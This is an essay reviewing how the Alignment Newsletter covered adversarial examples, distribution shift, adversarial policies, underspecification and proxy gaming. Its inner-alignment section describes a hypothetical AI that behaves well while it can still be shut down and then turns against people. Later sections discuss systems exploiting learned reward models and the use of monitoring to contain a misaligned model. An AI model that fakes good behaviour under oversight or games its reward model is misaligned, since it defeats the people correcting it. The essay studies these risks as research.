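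Shah was more cautious in issue 142 of the Alignment Newsletter, about an attack that needs no hidden pattern. CLIP labels a picture of an apple "iPod" if the apple has a piece of paper with that word taped to it. OpenAI said such attacks were a practical concern and required only pen and paper. Shah disliked the suggestion that CLIP was making a stupid mistake, since it had to finish a caption with one class name and might well have represented both the apple and the paper. The writer Gwern Branwen replied with links to demonstrations that better prompts greatly reduced the error, which Shah shared in issue 143 as showing that CLIP does "know" what it is looking at. The iPod attack is a different phenomenon from the one Ilyas and colleagues studied, because anyone can see the label and reading it is often helpful.

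Another item in issue 142 combined the two kinds of attack. Fort wrote the correct class on each CIFAR-10 picture, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. An imperceptible change to the pixels could still make CLIP wrong, and adding a new label made it right again. As Fort repeated these steps, CLIP's answer followed the most recent change. Further tests did not clearly explain the result. Shah was curious about it but did not say how it fit his earlier view.

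The hardest case to fit is in issue 138. Li Yuan and colleagues trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' brains, then used it to alter pictures of faces. The altered pictures made monkeys confuse human and monkey faces, and fairly often fooled people who had about a second to look. Shah objected that the changes were so large that there might no longer be a right answer. He still thought the result was good evidence that brains and artificial networks pick up similar features, perhaps because those features are natural for our environment. He also noted that pictures made with an ordinary face classifier did not fool the monkeys, so the two differ at least somewhat.

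In issue 62, Shah had written that models don't use the features that humans use. The two statements are compatible if models and humans share some features and attacks on ordinary networks exploit features that only the models use. Shah did not discuss the connection, so it is unclear whether he had changed his emphasis or was only reacting to a new result.

### The optimism of issue 80

Issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, from early 2020, includes Shah's summary of an interview he gave about five months earlier, around the time of issue 62. He guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they "start using the features / concepts / abstractions that humans are using". He thought much more intelligent systems would eventually find better concepts that are alien to people, but that systems about ten times as intelligent as humans would probably still use understandable ones.

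Issue 62 and the interview are in tension, though they don't strictly contradict each other, because the issue was about the image classifiers of 2019 and the interview was about more capable future systems. If non-robust features survive because they help a model predict, there is no reason to expect greater capability alone to remove them. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They thought researchers would have to build human assumptions into training to make models robust and interpretable. Shah expected models to learn understandable concepts as they became more capable, without that step.

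He did not say so himself, but he could reply that a system may mostly use human concepts and also rely on some patterns that people can't see, which would make it easier to oversee without making it robust. That fits his remark in the same issue that he is less worried about robustness than the researcher Adam Gleave is, and more worried about making an AI system that tries to do what people want.

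### Later explanations

Later work has cast doubt on whether non-robust features should be called "features". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues tested whether they are useful outside supervised learning, in which every training picture comes with a label. Non-robust features did poorly with methods that learn from unlabeled pictures, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, while robust features and ordinary pictures still worked well. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They also found that networks trained in the ordinary way on robust features mostly failed against a stronger set of attacks, which weakens the evidence from the first of the 2019 experiments.

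This counts against Shah's stronger version more than against the MIT group's narrower thesis. A shortcut that works on new labelled pictures still helps a classifier reduce its loss, and fixing bugs won't remove it. But if its usefulness depends on the training method, the shortcut is less likely to be a general fact about the world that people don't see.

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Suppose that reading one feature also picks up a tenth of the strength of each of 100 others. Usually only a few of those are active, so the error is small. But an attacker who shifts all 100 by 0.1, each in the harmful direction, changes the reading by 1. Many small effects add up, as with the 10,000 weak features, but here they come from interference and need not predict anything, which makes them closer to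 a bug.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on this idea. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, the researchers could only show that changing robustness changed superposition, because they had no method for controlling superposition in a real network. It is therefore still unknown whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability in the kind of network that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

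## From altered images to distribution shift, 2019 to 2021

In issue 62, Gilmer and Hendrycks asked researchers to test models against much more than small L_p changes. Hendrycks had already helped build one such test, and issues 63 and 64 covered two more that he worked on.

### Harder tests for image classifiers

ImageNet-C, the 2018 benchmark of image corruptions, takes the ImageNet test pictures and damages them in 15 ways, including blur, fog and heavy compression. Each kind of damage comes in five severities, so every picture has 75 altered versions. The damage is the same for every model, and no attacker adapts it. For each kind c, a model's score is

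CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ A(1, c) + … + A(5, c) ]

where E(s, c) is the model's error rate at severity s and A(s, c) is the error rate of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. The final score is the average over the 15 kinds. Without the division, the hardest kinds of damage would dominate the average. Researchers are not supposed to train on the same corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model copes with damage it has never seen.

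Issue 15 only linked to a summary, so there is no opinion from Shah on the benchmark itself.

Issue 63 covered *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019), which tests defences against attacks that their designers had not prepared for. (Kang was the first author of the version in the newsletter; Kaufmann joined for a later revision.) Kang and colleagues point out that most researchers train and test a defence against the same attack, although real developers are unlikely to know every attack in advance. According to Cody's summary, adversarial training against one L_p attack carried over reasonably well to other L_p attacks, but against other kinds of distortion, such as artificial snow, it helped little and sometimes made models worse.

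Comparing such different attacks is difficult, because a size of 8 means one thing for snow and another for pixel changes. The researchers chose sizes for each attack according to how much they lowered accuracy. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) introduced the resulting measure, Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

UAR = 100 × (the model's accuracy, summed over attack sizes) / (the accuracy of models trained against that attack, summed over the same sizes)

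If models trained against the snow attack average 50% accuracy and a model not trained against it averages 10%, the second model scores 20. A score near 100 means that a model does about as well as if it had been trained against the attack.

Cody was not very surprised by the result, given the "whack-a-mole" between attacks and defences. Shah read the paper as a call to stop focusing only on L_p balls, in line with Gilmer and Hendrycks's comment.

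A week or two later, issue 64 covered ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that popular classifiers consistently get wrong. In one, a dragonfly sits on a yellow plastic shovel, and the classifier labels the photograph "banana". *Natural Adversarial Examples* describes how Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that existing models could not classify by relying on easy cues. A standard network, DenseNet-121, got about 2% of them right. Flo Dorner, who wrote the summary, reported that neither adversarial training nor training meant to reduce reliance on texture helped much. Changing the network's architecture raised accuracy from around 5% to 15%.

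Shah was "particularly excited" about this dataset. He thought it was a significantly better way to evaluate new robustness techniques because it was much closer to a real-world test than artificial perturbations that researchers expect classifiers to withstand.

Later evidence mostly supports him. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Rohan Taori and colleagues, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often gave little or no robustness to shifts that arise naturally between datasets. A researcher who tested only on artificial noise could therefore adopt a technique that doesn't improve robustness on real photographs.

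ImageNet-A's makers selected pictures because classifiers failed on them, so an accuracy of 5% does not measure how often a classifier would fail on ordinary photographs. The dataset also covers only some of the ways photographs can differ. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) found methods that helped with changes in texture but not geography, and no method that helped consistently with every shift they tested.

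### More data

By late 2019, Hendrycks thought robustness to distribution shift was more tractable than some people in AI safety believed. They had speculated that more data and computing power alone could not solve it, and some took the difficulty as a sign that advanced AI was further away. In issue 76 of the Alignment Newsletter, he argued against this using two papers on models trained on between 100 million and a billion pictures, compared with about a million in the usual ImageNet training set.

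Robustness improved greatly on his own benchmarks. Accuracy on ImageNet-A reached 60%, though he thought more than 95% was achievable. He noted that one group had trained with alterations that overlapped with ImageNet-C's corruptions, which inflated its results somewhat. The other group had reported no gain on ImageNet-A because of a calculation error, and he found the 60% accuracy when he checked its models himself. He concluded that image classifiers could become robust to distribution shift before long, within the existing approach to deep learning.

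Taori and colleagues also found that larger training sets were the main exception to their discouraging results. But in the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a new way of altering training pictures that worked better than training on 1,000 times as much labelled data.

Shah added no opinion to Hendrycks's entry in issue 76. In January 2020, his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* described a "distinct shift" away from the L∞ threat model and cited ImageNet-A as one result. He called the L∞ ball an interesting unsolved research problem but "in no way a realistic threat model". He also said he had not been following adversarial examples closely and was no expert.

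### Opponents that win by playing badly

Adam Gleave, later a co-founder of FAR.AI, argued on the podcast AXRP (2020) that robustness may matter much more for systems that take actions than for classifiers, which only produce labels. He and colleagues had studied simulated two-player games between trained programs. Their paper *Adversarial Policies*, which Sudhanshu summarized in issue 70, showed that an opponent could win without playing well. In one game, a goalkeeper flailed about seemingly at random, and the kicker failed even to kick the ball. The weakness disappeared when the researchers hid the goalkeeper's movements from the kicker. Those unusual movements had evidently taken the kicker outside the situations it was trained on.

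In his summary of the podcast in issue 130, Shah pointed out that program A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. A program that has beaten many strong opponents in testing may therefore still lose to a weak one, and no single ranking would reveal this. In his January 2020 review, he had already described using such weak opponents to evaluate trained agents. Researchers often train and test an agent in the same environment, so a high score may only mean that the agent has memorized a sequence of moves.

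Sudhanshu wondered whether the problem would arise in games with a finite number of positions, where a program might have covered every situation. Go has a finite number of positions, but far too many for a program to cover. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports attempts to defend Go programs, including KataGo, against an opponent strategy that had beaten them. Two kinds of adversarial training stopped the original strategy, but the researchers then found new strategies that beat these defences and a program with a different type of network. The new strategies took more computing power to find, so the defences had made attacks harder to find without removing the weakness.

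### Many models for the same data

Issue 134 of the Alignment Newsletter, from early 2021, opened with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller, Dan Moldovan and colleagues. The paper gives a more general explanation of why models fail in new conditions. Underspecification means that many different models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Training produces one of these models, even though it fits the data no better than the others.

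Their epidemic example shows this with two unknown numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, S people out of N can still catch the disease and I people have it. If β is the rate at which an infected person passes it on and γ is the rate at which infected people recover, then

dI/dt = β · I · S/N − γ · I

At the start almost everybody can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and

I(t) ≈ I(0) · e^((β − γ)t)

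Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate only the difference between β and γ. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. The first weeks would fit β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, with infections lasting ten days on average, just as well as β = 0.6 and γ = 0.4, with infections lasting two and a half days. But if nothing interrupts the epidemic, about 94% of people would eventually catch the disease in the first case and about 58% in the second.

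For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues varied the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines things like a network's starting values and the order of its training pictures. If the data determined how the network should behave, changing the seed should make little difference on any test. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and between 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points on ImageNet-C, depending on the corruption. They found similar patterns in medical imaging and language processing.

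Shah appreciated the explanation but didn't think the problem was particularly novel. He found the neural network experiments "not that compelling". Even 0.024, an outlier, was not huge in absolute terms, especially since the researchers had changed the distribution.

He was right about the size of the spread. At a spread of 0.024, two networks would typically differ by two or three percentage points. That could matter to someone choosing between networks, but it's small compared with the accuracy networks lose on badly corrupted pictures. However, a small spread doesn't show that the training data determine which rule a network learns. Two networks can have the same accuracy and get different pictures wrong. And if every seed leads to the same shortcut, the spread will be zero even if a better rule fits the training data just as well.

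### Is inner alignment a case of underspecification?

Shah connected this research to alignment most clearly in the same opinion, where he described concerns about inner alignment as "primarily worries about underspecification, rather than distribution shift more generally". Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective it was trained on rather than another objective that also fits the training data. In his 2018-19 review, he described the standard worry that a system might seek influence, behave well while people could still shut it down, and turn against them once it had enough power. Such a system's behaviour in training would fit either objective.

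A few months later, in issue 153, Shah covered an experiment that fits his description well. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Shah especially liked this example because the program had clearly kept its abilities but lost the intended objective.

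He also explains in the description why he set aside distribution shift in general. Some failures in new conditions have nothing to do with an ambiguous objective. For example, a photograph may be too noisy for any model to classify, or a robot may lack the skill to walk on ice. The titles in Shah's index show that issue 66 had already separated "capability robustness" from "alignment robustness". A system without capability robustness fails through incompetence, while one without alignment robustness competently pursues the wrong thing, which is usually more dangerous.

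However, D'Amour and colleagues measured how much networks vary, while the main worry in inner alignment is which objective training tends to produce. If training reliably produces the simplest objective that fits, and that objective is wrong, every run will result in the same misaligned system. This is still underspecification, since a better objective would also fit, but comparing random seeds would not detect it. The method of the 2021 highlight is therefore a poor test for the problem that made Shah value the paper.

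The other difficulty concerns the adversarial examples of issue 62. Ilyas and colleagues argued that a classifier uses non-robust features because they reduce its loss. If so, a classifier that ignores those features does worse in training. Underspecification cannot fully explain this, because it applies to models that fit equally well. The corresponding problem in alignment would be a reward that favours the wrong behaviour from the start, which researchers usually call outer alignment. Shah's statement describes inner alignment well, but it connects inner alignment to only part of the research that the newsletter had followed, and the connection is weakest for the paper he had praised most.

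### Proxies and optimizers

Hendrycks offered a different connection that includes adversarial examples. Issue 167 of the newsletter, from late 2021, highlighted *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which he wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. They divide the field into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and what they call external safety, such as using machine learning against cyberattacks. Hendrycks also wrote the newsletter's summary and opinion of the paper.

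Hendrycks starts from proxy gaming, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while failing the goal itself. Nobody can write down everything people value, so developers train one model (the proxy) to judge outcomes and then train or direct another system (the optimizer) to get high scores from it. The optimizer will find the proxy's mistakes if those mistakes produce high scores. Hendrycks concludes that proxies "must become more robust to optimizers", and that this is the same as becoming more adversarially robust.

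Suppose a proxy judges plans correctly except for one in 100,000, which it rates far too highly. A random check of 1,000 plans would miss the fault 99% of the time. An optimizer that compares a million plans would meet about ten of the bad ones and prefer them to all the good ones. The proxy's average accuracy is almost perfect, and it gives almost no protection. The attacker in adversarial training looks for the allowed change that most increases a classifier's loss. An optimizer looks for

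max over available plans z of P(z)

where P is the proxy's score. The optimizer has no interest in error as such, but an error that raises P is as good to it as a real improvement.

In this search, an optimizer can choose any plan within its power, however strange, with no small limit ε. The argument therefore supports the broad robustness that Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018 much more than a defence against tiny pixel changes. Hendrycks ranked reliability in rare and extreme situations as a simpler, intermediate problem. He noted that nobody had a classifier that was reliable on unusual inputs, even for MNIST.

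Two years earlier, in issue 76, Shah had discussed a similar argument by Ben Pace that powerful AI would need security against powerful adversaries. Shah agreed that security is necessary when such adversaries exist. But he preferred to build systems that try to do what people want, so that "they never become adversarial in the first place", and wrote that securing people against a hostile and much more powerful system "should be the last approach".

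Hendrycks's version is harder to set aside this way. If developers use a learned proxy to teach a system what people want, the proxy has to withstand optimization during that training, before an aligned system exists. Shah's preferred solution may therefore depend on some of the robustness he hoped to do without. He did not add a reply to the entry in issue 167.

Hendrycks also wanted over a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and he expected interesting problems and prestige to attract them better than "alignment philosophy arguments". The paper avoided the term AGI for that reason. He warned that the field would not grow if alignment researchers sneered at people whose work was useful for both present and future systems, such as work on adversaries.

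### The ML Safety Newsletter

The same issue announced the first ML Safety Newsletter, in which Hendrycks would cover empirical safety research each month for a mainstream machine-learning audience. Shah was "very excited" about it. He wanted to know about these papers and considered them relevant to safety, but he had too much other alignment work to read. He also often found the papers hard to summarize or put in context because he did not work in these areas. He thought Hendrycks, who had written many such papers, would probably do a much better job. Shah recommended subscribing and said he would not link to every issue.

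This statement is about time and expertise, and it gives the papers' relevance as a reason to read them. It also fits the advice in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* that readers should not treat his selection as an evaluation of people's work. Hendrycks's newsletter did cover the subject. For example, *MLSN #3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup* includes more realistic image corruptions and a method for recognizing inputs unlike the training data.

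### The argument after 2021

FAR.AI developed the point about proxies in its 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Many alignment proposals use a helper model to train or check the main system. FAR.AI asked whether the main system could exploit the helper and whether training would reward it for doing so. The ratings below are subjective.

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
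| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned reward model, as in training from human feedback | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly imitating people who have AI assistance | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Most of the difference comes from the incentive. A system rewarded according to a helper's score gains by fooling the helper, but one that only copies examples does not.

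One commenter replied that people can correct the reward model during training. If a system finds an answer that the reward model wrongly rates highly, the answer will appear among those that people review. They will mark it as bad, and the reward model will learn from the correction. On this view, a vulnerable reward model mainly means that training needs more human feedback. The commenter expected commercial pressure and ordinary scaling to keep the amount of extra feedback low, and doubted that work on adversarial robustness was the best way to reduce it, but still saw many important reasons to do that work.

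The reply is plausible for errors that people can recognize and can tolerate once. It is weaker when a plan looks good to the reviewers too, or when a system's first serious mistake does lasting damage. The Go results are also a reason for caution, because each round of correction left other weaknesses to find.

Measuring progress has become harder too. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, argue that the problems studied in language models are less clearly defined than those studied in image classifiers. An L_p attack can change an image only within a fixed limit, and it succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. An attacker can give a language model almost any text, and people may disagree about whether its answer is harmful. Because progress on the simpler problem has been slow, Rando and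 colleagues warn that another decade of work may not produce much.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which Shah later wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to build an aligned model, partly through "amplified oversight" and partly through robust training. In amplified oversight, AI helps people judge a system's behaviour. Robust training is meant to make good behaviour hold in situations that the oversight did not cover. The second line of defence is to use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.
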